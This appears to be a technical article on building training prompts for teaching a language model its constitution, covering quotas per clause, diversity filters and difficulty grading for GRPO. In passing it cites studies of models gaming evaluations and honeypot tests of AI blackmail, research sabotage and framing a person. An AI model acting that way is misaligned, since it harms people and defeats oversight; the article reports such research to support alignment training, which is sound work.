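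The post's main text describes the pipeline slightly differently. The team first breaks the constitution into sections that different prompts can address, and Claude reviews each prompt before any model answers it. The main text also identifies the generator as Claude Sonnet 4. The team preferred it to the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they were trying to remove.

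When the team left out the prompt rewrite, the trained model behaved about as well, but when they left out the answer rewrite, it behaved much worse. This suggests that a developer with limited time should spend it on the answers. But the comparison covered only one kind of misbehaviour, and the unrevised prompts already came from a careful process, so the result is no evidence that developers can train a model on a clause without suitable prompts.

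Kutasov and colleagues report that the dataset has 3 million tokens. The power-grid conversation is roughly 900 words long, or perhaps 1,200 tokens. If it is typical, the dataset contains about 2,500 conversations.

### Adapting the stages to a quota

The process in the appendix starts from a concern, so it can leave most of the constitution uncovered. Suppose a developer applied it to the 75 public principles with the same concern about self-interested AI, and Claude picked out eight principles on honesty, safety and restraint. The dataset would cover only about 11 percent of the principles, and almost certainly not the one on accessibility.

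The developer can fix this by skipping the first step and going through the list of clauses instead. The later steps can stay the same, as long as they produce enough drafts. With one scenario for each combination of clause and type, a clause gets only as many drafts as it has types. Filling the quota of 50 in the earlier example took about 83 drafts, and few clauses have that many distinct types of prompt. Nine types with ten scenarios each would give 90 drafts.

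Some clauses also need a different kind of scenario. The difficult advice scenarios test whether a model keeps to a principle when there is a good argument for abandoning it. But a model may give a blind user a table without being tempted to, just by answering as it usually does. For the accessibility clause, the generator should look for ordinary tasks where the usual answer would be poor.

### Giving the generator instructions

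*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) studies whether later training that rewards bad behaviour can undo a model's training on a constitution. The researchers first taught gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, a constitution with five rules: never game an evaluation, be honest, prefer six listed cheeses to six others, favour America, and avoid harm. The model did not already have the preferences about cheese and America, so the researchers could easily see whether it had learned them.

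Claude Opus 4.8 wrote prompts that the researchers call "constitution questions". It first listed domains of conversation, each broad enough for 50 different questions. It then wrote questions for one domain at a time, with a list of question types as a loose guide.

Under the instructions, each question should give the assistant a chance to show the relevant conduct without forcing it into a slogan or a refusal. The question should not mention the constitution or hint at the intended answer, and it should make sense on its own, with no missing files or earlier messages. Claude was to "prefer ordinary useful requests over conspicuous alignment tests" and avoid fiction, role-play and hypotheticals.

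The researchers removed near-duplicates and used another prompt to have Claude filter out questions that lacked necessary context. They instructed Claude to keep a question only if a model could answer it truthfully and usefully from the question itself and well-established general knowledge, and to drop it when in doubt.

Three of the published questions show how well the method worked:

- One user asks for an opinion on tariffs that protect American makers of electric cars. The rule about favouring America clearly changes the answer, because a model without it would probably set out both sides.
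- Another asks for the creamiest cheese to put in a bowl of chili. The model recommends cream cheese, which it might have done anyway, but the rule also requires it to state its preferences openly, and it does.
- A third user has software tests that check only whether a target is empty, and asks if this is meaningful verification. The model replies that the check is very shallow.

The answer judge marked the reply about software tests as following the rule against gaming evaluations. But that rule is about how the assistant does its own work, and a competent assistant would criticise the user's tests even without it. This looks like a near-miss prompt, which uses a clause's setting but has the same right response with or without the clause.

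The generator's instructions may explain why such questions got through. Khursheed and colleagues define constitution questions as ones where one of the rules applies, but they gave Claude all five rules for both steps and did not assign a rule to each question. Claude had to cover all five across the set of domains, with no quota for any rule. They fine-tuned on 2,052 constitution questions, which would be about 410 per rule if Claude had divided them evenly.

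The answer judge's verdicts could help to check this. For every answer, Claude recorded whether each rule was followed, violated or not applicable, so the researchers could count the questions to which each rule applied. However, the honesty rule applied to any answer containing a factual claim, so nearly all 2,052 questions would count towards honesty, including many where an honest answer was never in doubt. Counting the prompts that trigger a clause needs a stricter test than whether the rule applied.

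The filters may also have removed more questions for some rules than for others. The missing-context filter excluded questions that called for unsupported comparisons between companies or products, or for laws and policies that an assistant should look up. The rule about favouring America concerns these subjects, so it may have yielded fewer questions than the cheese rule. With a quota for each rule, the researchers would have noticed any shortfall and could have generated more questions to fill it.

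### Prompts that ask about a clause on purpose

Khursheed and colleagues wrote another group of prompts from one section of the constitution at a time. Two of their three versions of the constitution have a section on what reason the model should give when someone asks why it behaves as it does. In one version it should cite the constitution, and in the other it should explain how its conduct serves America. This section doesn't apply to ordinary questions about cheese or tariffs.

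For these "self-reflection" prompts, Claude received the text of one section and wrote messages asking why the assistant behaves that way. It was not allowed to suggest a reason. For example, "Why do you always recommend cheddar?" would be acceptable, but "Is it your training that makes you recommend cheddar?" would not. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, removed messages that hinted at a reason or assumed an earlier conversation.

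For most clauses, such messages would be restating prompts, which repeat or ask about the clause without creating a situation in which it applies. Here, asking the question creates that situation. The third version of the constitution gives no reasons for its rules, and the researchers left these prompts out when they trained on it.

### From questions to training

The researchers used constitution questions in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For fine-tuning, gpt-oss-20b answered the questions with the constitution in its instructions, and Claude judged the answers and the reasoning. The researchers then removed the constitution from the instructions and trained the model on the responses that passed. They mixed the 2,052 questions with the same number of mathematics problems and 1,000 programming problems.

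Reinforcement learning ran for 60 steps. With the two versions of the constitution that give reasons, each step used 58 prompts:

| Type of prompt | Prompts per step | Total over 60 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Constitution questions | 16 | 960 |
| Mathematics problems | 16 | 960 |
| Programming problems | 16 | 960 |
| General chat | 8 | 480 |
| Self-reflection questions | 2 | 120 |

The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, so the 960 places for constitution questions produced 15,360 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each answer against the whole constitution, which is practical with only five rules. The judge therefore always had the rule that the question was meant to invoke. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was helpful and broke no rule, and 0 otherwise.

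All three versions of the constitution used the same fine-tuning questions. This is less of a problem than it was for Huang and colleagues' two constitutions, because the three versions have the same rules and differ in the reasons behind them.

The self-contained format limited what a model could learn from the questions. A model usually games an evaluation while doing a task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. In a single message, a user can ask about such behaviour or set a small task, but cannot easily recreate a long programming session. Rewarding the model for following the rule in these conversations did not carry over to programming tasks. For a clause about how a model uses tools, the generator probably needs to write tasks that involve tools.

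### How much of the constitution to show

The pipelines differ in what the generator has in front of it:

| Prompts | Generator | Seed |
|---|---|---|
| Maiya and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Handwritten examples for each assertion |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | The constitution and a concern, then each selected principle |
| Khursheed and colleagues, constitution questions | Claude Opus 4.8 | All five rules, with one domain at a time |
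| Khursheed and colleagues, self-reflection questions | Claude Opus 4.8 | One section of the constitution |

Showing a generator only one clause makes quotas easy to enforce, because the tag for each draft is obvious. But without the exceptions to that clause, the generator may write prompts for which the clause gives the wrong answer. OpenAI's guidance on short refusals, for example, has such an exception.

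Including the whole constitution in each request gives the generator those exceptions and lets it write prompts in which clauses conflict. This adds little text when the constitution has five rules, but much more when it is long. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic's is more than 35,000 tokens. Suppose a 35,000-token constitution has 100 clauses, each needing about 83 drafts, and the generator writes ten drafts per request. Each clause then needs nine requests, for a total of 900. The generator has to read 31.5 million tokens if every request includes the whole document, compared with 270,000 if each includes only 300 tokens of relevant text.

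Cost is probably a smaller problem than the risk that a generator with no assigned clause neglects the less prominent ones.

A good compromise is to give the generator one target clause along with the parts of the constitution that limit or outrank it. Khursheed and colleagues did something similar when they generated documents about the model for an earlier stage of training. The generator received the constitution and a few specific assertions to write about. A judge then checked that each document demonstrated a particular assertion and was consistent with the whole constitution.

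A developer could check prompts in the same way. A judge would first decide whether the prompt triggers its target clause and then whether another clause should override it.

### From the accessibility clause to a prompt

For the accessible half of the accessibility clause, the developer could give the generator this statement: "The assistant adapts its answers so that people with disabilities can use them."

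The next step is to find situations in which this would change an answer. One way is to ask what a typical answer takes for granted about the user:

| User and request | What a typical answer takes for granted |
|---|---|
| A blind user wants to compare three phone plans | The user can scan a table |
| A deaf user wants to dispute a bank charge | The user can phone the bank |
| A user with one usable hand wants a curry recipe | The user can hold and chop an onion |
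| A dyslexic user wants to know what a landlord's letter requires | The user can easily read long paragraphs |
| A user with chronic fatigue wants a revision timetable | The user has the same energy every day |

If the developer wants 50 prompts, each situation could supply ten.

The generator then turns a situation into a scenario by filling in specific facts. In the phone-plan scenario, a blind woman who uses a screen reader has narrowed her choice to three plans that differ in price, data allowance and contract length. She listens to podcasts on the bus, so she needs a fair amount of data. A typical answer would put the plans in a table.

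The generator should write down these facts before it writes the prompt, because only some of them belong in the message. The user would mention her podcasts and the prices, but she would not explain that a typical answer contains a table.

A first draft of the prompt might be: "As a blind person, I need an accessible comparison of phone plans that accommodates my disability." This largely restates the clause. It also doesn't include the plans to compare, so the missing-context filter that Khursheed and colleagues used would reject it.

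A second draft could include the plans and end with "Please don't use a table, because my screen reader can't handle it." The request is realistic, but it no longer triggers the clause, because any model that follows the user's instructions should avoid the table, whether or not its constitution mentions disability.

A third draft leaves the model to work out what the user needs:

> can you compare these for me? I mostly stream podcasts on the bus. Northline is £12 a month for 20GB, 12 month contract. Pico is £15 for 50GB and I can leave whenever. Harbour is £9 for 8GB but it's 24 months. I'm on a screen reader btw

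The prompt now contains everything the model needs to compare the plans, and it mentions the screen reader without saying what to do about it. The developer can store the prompt with a clause tag and a short note for the judge. In the note, the developer might write that a good response describes each plan in a few short lines, gets the figures right and does not dwell on the user's blindness. The model in training would see only the prompt.

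To test whether the prompt triggers the clause, the developer could have the same model answer it twice, once with the clause in its system prompt and once without. If only the answer without the clause contains a table, the clause has affected the answer. Maiya and colleagues generated similar pairs for training, but the two answers in each pair came from different models, so some of the differences between the answers may not have been due to the constitution.

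This test can reject prompts that do trigger the clause, because a model that already adapts its answers for screen readers will do so both times. The developer can avoid that mistake by changing the prompt instead of the system prompt. Without its last sentence, the message is an ordinary request for a comparison, and a table would be a good answer. Adding that sentence makes a table a poor answer, whatever a particular model writes.

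## Keeping the prompts different from one another

The phone-plan prompt fills one place in a quota of 50. If the developer sent the same request to the generator 49 more times, many of the new drafts would probably also feature a blind user comparing phone plans. Each request includes no record of the earlier drafts, so the most likely idea keeps coming back.

### How alike a model's answers are

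Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) measured this repetition on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. They had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times, then compared the embeddings of the answers on a scale where 1 means the same direction. In 79 percent of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair.

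These figures probably overstate the problem. Two answers to one request share a subject and often a format, so their similarity score is fairly high even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20 to 32 percent of answer pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity. Nobody knows how much of the rest is specific to models, because neither team collected human answers to the same requests.

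Counting ideas shows more clearly how varied a set of answers is. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The answers contained 37 different comparisons, but 26 of those appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. Models could therefore produce rare comparisons, though most of the answers with several metaphors came from five models.

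One likely cause is the human feedback used to train most chat models. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined pairs of responses that raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the more typical response, meaning the one that a model without such training found more probable. If several responses are equally good, training on these ratings changes their probabilities as follows:

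probability after training ∝ (probability before training)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β is how strongly the training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours the most common answer. Suppose a generator originally chose a blind user 50 percent of the time, a deaf user 30 percent and a dyslexic user 20 percent. If γ is 3, the shares become 78, 17 and 5 percent.

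### Five ways for prompts to differ

Prompts can differ in wording, topic, user, format and situation. Here, two prompts pose the same situation if the clause calls for the same change in the response. The table shows how a second prompt could differ from the original phone-plan prompt in each of these ways.

| What differs | Second prompt |
|---|---|
| Wording | The same user asks, "which of these is the best deal?" |
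| Topic | A blind user wants to compare three laptops |
| User | A blind retired teacher wants to compare the phone plans |
| Format | The request comes late in a conversation, after a phone shop's system prompt |
| Situation | A deaf user wants to dispute a bank charge, and the usual advice is to phone |

Only the last prompt requires new behavior from the model under the accessibility clause. The other four still require it to avoid a table. Those four are useful because a model trained only on phone plans might learn a rule that applies only to phone plans. But 50 prompts like those four would cover only one situation.

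### Filters that compare two prompts

The simplest filters count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though other words may come in between. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, the usual score is:

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

Identical texts have a ROUGE-L score of 1, and texts with no words in common have a score of 0. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) popularised using this score to filter model-written training data. They started with 175 handwritten tasks and showed GPT-3 eight at a time, usually a mix of human-written and generated ones, as examples for writing more. They added a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every existing instruction was below 0.7. The final set had 52,445 instructions, averaging about 16 words each.

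*SeRL* (2025), which trains models on instructions they generate themselves, still used the same threshold. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) reports that a threshold of 0.7 discarded about half of the generated instructions, while 0.85 discarded roughly 20 percent.

Consider two prompts for the accessibility clause, leaving out the details of the plans:

- "Can you compare these three phone plans for me? I'm on a screen reader."
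- "Which of these mobile deals is best for me? I'm blind and my laptop reads everything aloud."

The prompts have 14 and 17 words. Their longest shared sequence is four words ("these", "for", "me", "I'm"), so the score is 2 × 4 / 31, or about 0.26. Both would easily pass the filter, although they present the same situation.

The filter can also wrongly reject a useful prompt. If the first user were "on a tight budget" instead of "on a screen reader", the two versions would share 12 of their 14 words and score 0.86, so the filter would reject one of them even at the looser threshold. But only the screen-reader version triggers the clause, so the pair could help a model learn when to apply it. A developer who writes such pairs on purpose should exempt them from the filter.

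Embeddings can catch paraphrases that word counts miss. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings, a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity multiplies the matching entries of two vectors, adds the results, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. *Agent World Model* (2026) used a cosine threshold of 0.85 when expanding 100 popular websites into 1,000 scenarios for training agents. *NexForge* (2026), which also generates tasks for agents, used the same threshold.

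The right threshold depends on the embedding model and on how similar the prompts should be. All the prompts for one clause share some subject matter, as did the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues compared, so a threshold that works across a broad set could reject prompts about different situations as duplicates. A developer could have people label a few dozen pairs of prompts for each clause as describing the same situation or different ones, then choose the threshold that best separates the two groups.

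Cosine similarity may still track topic more closely than situation. A blind user's requests about laptops and train tickets could score as dissimilar even though both need the same kind of answer. A judge could instead compare the notes on good responses that the developer stores with the prompts.

### Measuring a whole set

A filter ensures that no two prompts are too close, but it doesn't measure how varied the whole set is. The most common measure of variety is the average distance between pairs of prompts, which can hide a lot of repetition. Suppose every pair in a set of 25 prompts has a similarity of 0.3, and the developer adds an exact copy of each prompt. Half of the 50 prompts are now redundant, but only 25 of the 1,225 pairs are copies, so the average similarity rises only to about 0.31.

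The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, handles copies better. It estimates how many completely different items would be as diverse as the set. To calculate it for n prompts, the developer puts their pairwise similarities in an n-by-n table, divides every entry by n, and finds the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result. These are numbers that sum to 1 and show how evenly the variation is spread. The score is then:

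Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

It runs from 1, if all the prompts are identical, to n, if no two are at all similar. Adding one copy of every prompt leaves it unchanged.

For two prompts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The two requests from blind users show how much the choice of similarity measure matters. The embedding figure is only illustrative.

| Similarity between the two prompts | Value | Vendi score |
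|---|---:|---:|
| ROUGE-L | 0.26 | 1.93 |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| Same situation (1 if yes, 0 if no) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By shared words, the developer has almost two separate prompts. By situation, there is only one.

The score also reflects how evenly a set covers its situations. If similarity is 1 within a situation and 0 between situations, a set of 50 prompts spread equally over five situations has a score of 5. If 46 of the prompts cover one situation and the other four situations have one prompt each, the score falls to about 1.5.

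Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity. They built datasets that varied in the number of categories, how evenly items were spread across them, or how different the categories were, and checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. Several measures outperformed average pairwise distance. Graph Entropy, which is calculated from a network of the embeddings, did best overall, and they recommended the Vendi score as the second choice. No measure responded to only one of these three kinds of variation.

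When Su and colleagues used an embedding model designed to capture writing style, the measures could not detect differences in meaning. Their real texts were sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, so the rankings may not hold for 50 long prompts about a single clause.

### Planning variety before generation

Filters can only remove drafts. If the generator never writes a prompt about a deaf user, filtering won't add one, so the developer has to plan for variety before generation begins.

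One option is to build the prompts from a grid of attributes. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents that serve several people handle private information appropriately, lists every combination of its attributes and removes the invalid ones. It then applies its policy to each remaining combination to find the right outcome, and checks that every attribute changes the outcome for at least some combinations. For the accessibility clause, five disabilities, six tasks and three formats would give 90 combinations. The grid would leave out the brand of phone, because it never changes what the clause requires.

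A grid can quickly become too large to cover in full, so a developer may have to sample from it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated requests meant to force a model to choose between two values. Their list of 3,307 values has almost 5.5 million possible pairs, so they drew 150,000 pairs at random. For each request, they also generated versions in which the user already leaned towards one of the two values, which tripled the number of draft requests. They divided the work among three models because each tended to produce different topics and styles.

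Many developers instead give the generator a user profile, often called a persona. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, compared two sets of prompts generated from personas with two sets written by people. The generated prompts were more repetitive on all five measures. One measure was compression, since repetitive text shrinks more when compressed. The generated text shrank by factors of 2.84 and 3.20, against 2.58 and 2.47 for the human text. The comparison had no prompts from the same generators without personas, so it can't show whether personas made the prompts more varied.

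Kambhatla and colleagues also had models answer creative-writing prompts as different personas. This made the wording of the larger models' answers more varied, but a short description such as "a PR manager" worked about as well as a detailed one. For the accessibility clause, it is probably enough to say that the user is dyslexic and has a letter from a landlord, without adding a paragraph about their career.

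Asking for several drafts in one request also helps, because the generator writes each draft with the earlier ones in its context. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked for several responses along with the probability of each. In creative writing, this made the responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. They could also ask only for unlikely responses, such as those with a probability below 0.10. Quality declined when they requested too many at once, so a developer who needs 90 drafts might ask for five at a time in 18 requests.

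Kutasov and colleagues combine several drafts per request with a tree of categories. They developed the method for documents about Anthropic's constitution but write that it also works for conversations. Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, then divides each type into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. This produces several thousand subtypes. For each one, Claude writes several documents in the same context.

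For a clause, the first level of the tree could be situations and the second tasks. Five situations with six tasks each and three drafts per task would give 90 drafts. Since the generator works on one branch at a time, it can't write all 90 about blind users.

The instructions for the documents also tell Claude never to use common names, including Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez, Sarah and Emily. A name that recurs across thousands of documents is an obvious sign of machine writing, and a model could learn to associate it with the lesson. The guidance on prompts deals with a similar habit, starting system prompts with "You are ...". Such rules are easy to add, but they change only the surface. A blind user who wants to compare phone plans poses the same situation whether she is called Sarah or Ottoline. The generator may also start overusing other names and openings, so the developer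 should count them again after each batch.

### When filters and quotas conflict

A quota pushes the developer to accept more prompts, and without a diversity filter, near-duplicates can fill it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which tests whether programming agents go beyond their instructions, warns that near-duplicates "inflate apparent coverage". But filtering can also leave a clause with too few prompts.

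Suppose the constitution has both the accessibility clause and a clause on plain language, each with a quota of 50. The developer generates prompts for the accessibility clause first. Many involve dyslexic users with difficult letters, and the generator later writes similar prompts for the plain-language clause. If the filter compares each new prompt with the whole set, as the one in *Self-Instruct* does, it might reject 30 of the 50 plain-language prompts, or could reject nearly all of them if there is more overlap. If the developer had started with the plain-language clause, the filter would have rejected accessibility prompts instead.

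If the filter compares prompts only within each clause, both quotas fill, but 30 of the 100 prompts are near-duplicates and only 70 are distinct. The 30 repeated requests get twice the weight in training. The repetition still has some value if the judge applies a different clause each time.

A reasonable compromise is to merge duplicates across the whole set instead of deleting them. The developer keeps one copy under its main clause and tags it with the other clause as secondary. The developer then adds a replacement prompt for the other clause, such as a request from a fluent reader who wants a tax rule explained simply. Generating prompts for the clauses in rotation also keeps the shared situations from all going to the first clause.

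The audit in *NexForge* could be adapted to find overlapping clauses. Its 5,600 scenarios fall into two groups, terminal work and office work, and the audit counts how often a scenario's nearest neighbour belongs to the other group. This happened for 0.16 to 3.64 percent of scenarios, depending on how they were generated. If the same test on prompts for two clauses gave a much higher percentage, the clauses might overlap, or the prompts might not reflect the difference between them.

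*Agent World Model* caps the number of scenarios in each category so that common types, such as online shopping, don't dominate. Applying the same kind of cap to each clause would keep any clause from getting too many prompts, but it wouldn't add prompts for clauses that have too few.

A narrow clause may cover too few distinct situations to fill its quota. Suppose it covers only 20, and the generator is equally likely to choose any of them. Once the generator has found 15, three-quarters of its new drafts repeat an earlier situation. Finding all 20 takes about 72 drafts on average, and more if some situations are likelier than others. If a filter allows only one prompt per situation, the clause can yield at most 20 prompts, so it can never fill a quota of 50.

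Counting the valid combinations in a grid can reveal this before generation begins, and *PiSAs* includes an automatic check that its requested quotas are feasible. The developer can then lower the quota to 20 or allow several prompts per situation, varying the topic, user and format. In the second case, it makes sense to record both the number of prompts and the number of situations, since "50 prompts, 20 situations" describes the coverage much better than "50 prompts".

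Another approach drops the threshold and selects a fixed number of drafts. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues chose subsets whose closest members were as far apart as possible, giving extra weight to requests on which models disagreed. A developer could similarly pick the 50 most spread-out drafts from 90. This always fills the quota, even if the drafts cover only 20 situations, so the developer still needs to look at the closest pairs. The method also tends to select outliers, some of which are unusual only because they are badly written.

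### Varying everything except the user's message

Evidence that variety improves training on a constitution is limited. In one relevant experiment, Kutasov and colleagues varied the setting of each request but kept the request itself. They started with reinforcement learning prompts on a range of topics. Most of the user messages contained a harmful request or an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards, and the system prompt was usually short or absent.

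The team made new versions of these prompts but kept the user messages the same. They added tool definitions, though none of the tools were useful for the request, and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, some of which tried to describe when helping would be acceptable. The training still consisted of conversations with a user, not independent work.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on different mixes and gave them the blackmail test and similar "honeypot" tests about sabotaging research and framing a person for a crime. Models improved faster on these tests when their training included the new versions of the prompts. They call the improvement "small but significant" in their results, but write in the introduction to the same post that the new prompts substantially reduced misbehaviour.

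The result suggests that a model can learn more from the same requests if they appear in different settings. That matters for quotas, because adding formats may still help when a clause has run out of situations. But the team changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the comparison doesn't show which one helped. The new system prompts may also have made the requests harder to refuse, which could explain part of the gain. Adding tool definitions also made the training look more like the honeypot tests, which involve tools.

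The experiment did not compare varied user messages with repetitive ones, or many situations with few, so a developer can't use it to determine how many distinct situations a clause needs or how strict a filter should be.

It does show a risk in filtering by user message alone, since the filter would have rejected every new version as an exact duplicate. If the filter compares the full text instead, two unrelated requests can look alike because they share a long system prompt. The developer can avoid both mistakes by comparing the system prompts and user messages separately, and rejecting a draft only if both are close to those of the same earlier prompt.

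## Grading how difficult a prompt is

A model can learn very little from fifty varied prompts if it already follows the clause on all of them. Developers therefore grade each prompt's difficulty, defined as how often a given model fails to follow the clause on it, as scored by a given judge.

### Difficulty depends on the model and the judge

The phone-plan prompt is difficult for a model that puts every comparison in a table but easy for one that tends to write plain prose. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) adds that difficulty also depends on what counts as success, because a task that is hard to complete in one attempt may be easy when several are allowed.

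Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, measured how much a prompt's difficulty depends on the model answering it. They had a judge compare two answers to each of a set of ordinary user requests. The judge found the two answers equally good for 8.1 percent of the requests when a model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote them, and for 40.5 percent when a model with 4 billion parameters answered the same requests. Many more of the requests were therefore too easy for the larger model.

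Changing the judge can also change the grade. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had three models check the same 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent as problematic, and o3 35.5 percent. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), which tests whether models keep to a brief over several turns, also found that the share of low-scoring conversations depended on the judge. But the change in each model's score under pressure was similar across judges, differing by at most 0.18 points. A single judge may therefore be better for tracking a model's progress than for deciding how hard a prompt is.

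A prompt's difficulty grade also changes as the model trains. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, trained a small model on 1,023 mathematics problems. Over 100 training steps, its average reward rose by 0.38 on the easiest group and by 0.04 on the hardest. Grades from before training therefore go out of date fastest for prompts the model learns easily.

### Four signals of difficulty

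The most direct signal of a prompt's difficulty is the failure rate. The model answers the prompt several times, and the judge counts the failures. This estimate is noisy when there are few answers. For example, a model that fails 40 percent of the time still has about an 8 percent chance of producing five answers with no failures (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08).

Chakma and colleagues studied how many answers a reliable label needs. They called a problem hard if the model solved it at most 10 percent of the time, and estimated how well two independent rounds of labelling would match. Their measure was the number of problems labelled hard in both rounds divided by the number labelled hard in at least one:

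| Answers per problem | Predicted agreement between two rounds |
|---:|---:|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |

These numbers depend on the model, the problems and the threshold, since most disagreement concerns problems near the threshold. They also depend on how a developer combines the answers. Pooling 128 answers gave an agreement of 0.88 in practice, but splitting them into four batches and labeling a problem hard only if it was hard in all four gave 0.79.

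A developer can estimate the failure rate for a whole clause with far fewer answers per prompt. Fifty prompts with eight answers each give 400 answers, and if 40 percent of them fail, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. This is accurate enough to help set quotas, even though eight answers are too few to estimate any one prompt's failure rate accurately.

A graded score gives more information about each answer than a pass or fail. If a response to the blind user avoids a table but crams all three plans into one dense paragraph, a judge could give it 3 out of 5. Comparing answers directly may work better still. When Kim and colleagues used pairwise comparison to choose which prompts to make harder, the trained models averaged 43.2 on three benchmarks, against 42.5 when they chose prompts whose scores varied little. Their judge also had to check for meaningful weaknesses, because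 two equally poor answers do not mean the prompt is easy.

Developers can also grade a prompt's difficulty using other models' responses. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defines difficulty as the share of a set of reference models that answer incorrectly. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues instead measured how much models disagree. They scored 12 models' responses on a scale of 0 to 6 for how strongly each favoured a particular value, then took the standard deviation of the scores.

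Models don't always disagree more on harder prompts. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges found that this broke the Model Spec's rules on presenting different views. Because the models agreed, measuring disagreement alone would have missed this failure. When another user asked how to build self-defence tools, all the models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer alternatives. Although the responses differed considerably, the judges passed them all.

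Asking the generator to rate its own prompts takes the least effort, but the available evidence suggests these ratings are unreliable. Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, had GPT-4o write hard programming problems, and it then labelled almost all of them "Medium". In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated economics exam tasks from 1 to 10. They could identify the very hardest tasks, but otherwise their ratings had little relation to their own success. A developer might use self-ratings to decide which drafts to test first, but not as a substitute for testing.

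### Why equal rewards teach nothing

Difficulty matters especially in reinforcement learning methods that compare several answers to one prompt. A widely used example is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of G answers, each answer receives a reward, and GRPO calculates how much better or worse each one did than the group:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

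Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. If every answer gets the same reward, every advantage is zero (a tiny constant in the denominator avoids division by zero), and the model learns nothing from the rewards for that prompt. Some versions of GRPO also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, and that penalty still applies.

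Suppose a judge gives each answer 1 or 0, and the model passes with probability p. The chance that all G answers receive the same reward is:

p^G + (1 − p)^G

The first term is the chance that all the answers pass, and the second is the chance that they all fail.

| Pass rate | All 8 answers agree | All 16 answers agree |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 80% | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 95% | 66.3% | 44.0% |
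| 99% | 92.3% | 85.1% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a 5 percent pass rate wastes as many groups as a 95 percent pass rate. If a clause has 50 prompts and the model passes each of them 95 percent of the time, only about 17 of the 50 groups of eight will contain both passes and failures to learn from.

*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) shows that a prompt's difficulty affects how often it provides a signal and how that signal is distributed across answers, but not the signal's total size when there is one. In every group of eight answers that includes both passes and failures, the squared advantages add up to 7. If four answers pass and four fail, each pass has an advantage of about 0.94 and each failure about −0.94. If only one passes, it has an advantage of 2.47 and the other seven have −0.35 each, so a rare success has a strong influence on training.

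Graded scores make exact ties less common, but dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences between scores. A group with four scores of 90 and four of 91 gets almost the same advantages as one with four scores of 10 and four of 91. If the one-point difference is only noise in the judge's scoring, the model still learns from it. This is most likely on easy prompts, where all the answers are about equally good.

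### Filtering prompts by pass rate

The simplest filter runs before training. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) had the starting model answer each question several times and kept questions whose pass rate fell within a chosen range. Running the model on questions that needed web searches was expensive, so for those the researchers used another model's answers and kept questions it passed less than 30 percent of the time.

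Other filters update during training. *ReNCE* (2026) kept only prompts on which at least half of the model's answers were wrong but at least one was right. This worked better than only removing groups of answers with equal rewards. It also permanently dropped any prompt that the model passed more than 80 percent of the time.

Sha and colleagues first estimated difficulty by having a smaller model answer each of 250 mathematics problems 16 times, then updated the estimates with results from training. Compared with the same method without the first estimates, this cut the share of answer groups with equal rewards in the first ten steps by 55 percent, but final accuracy was about the same. When they added their method to one that discards equal-reward groups and generates replacements, the model needed 10.6 percent fewer answers to reach the same accuracy.

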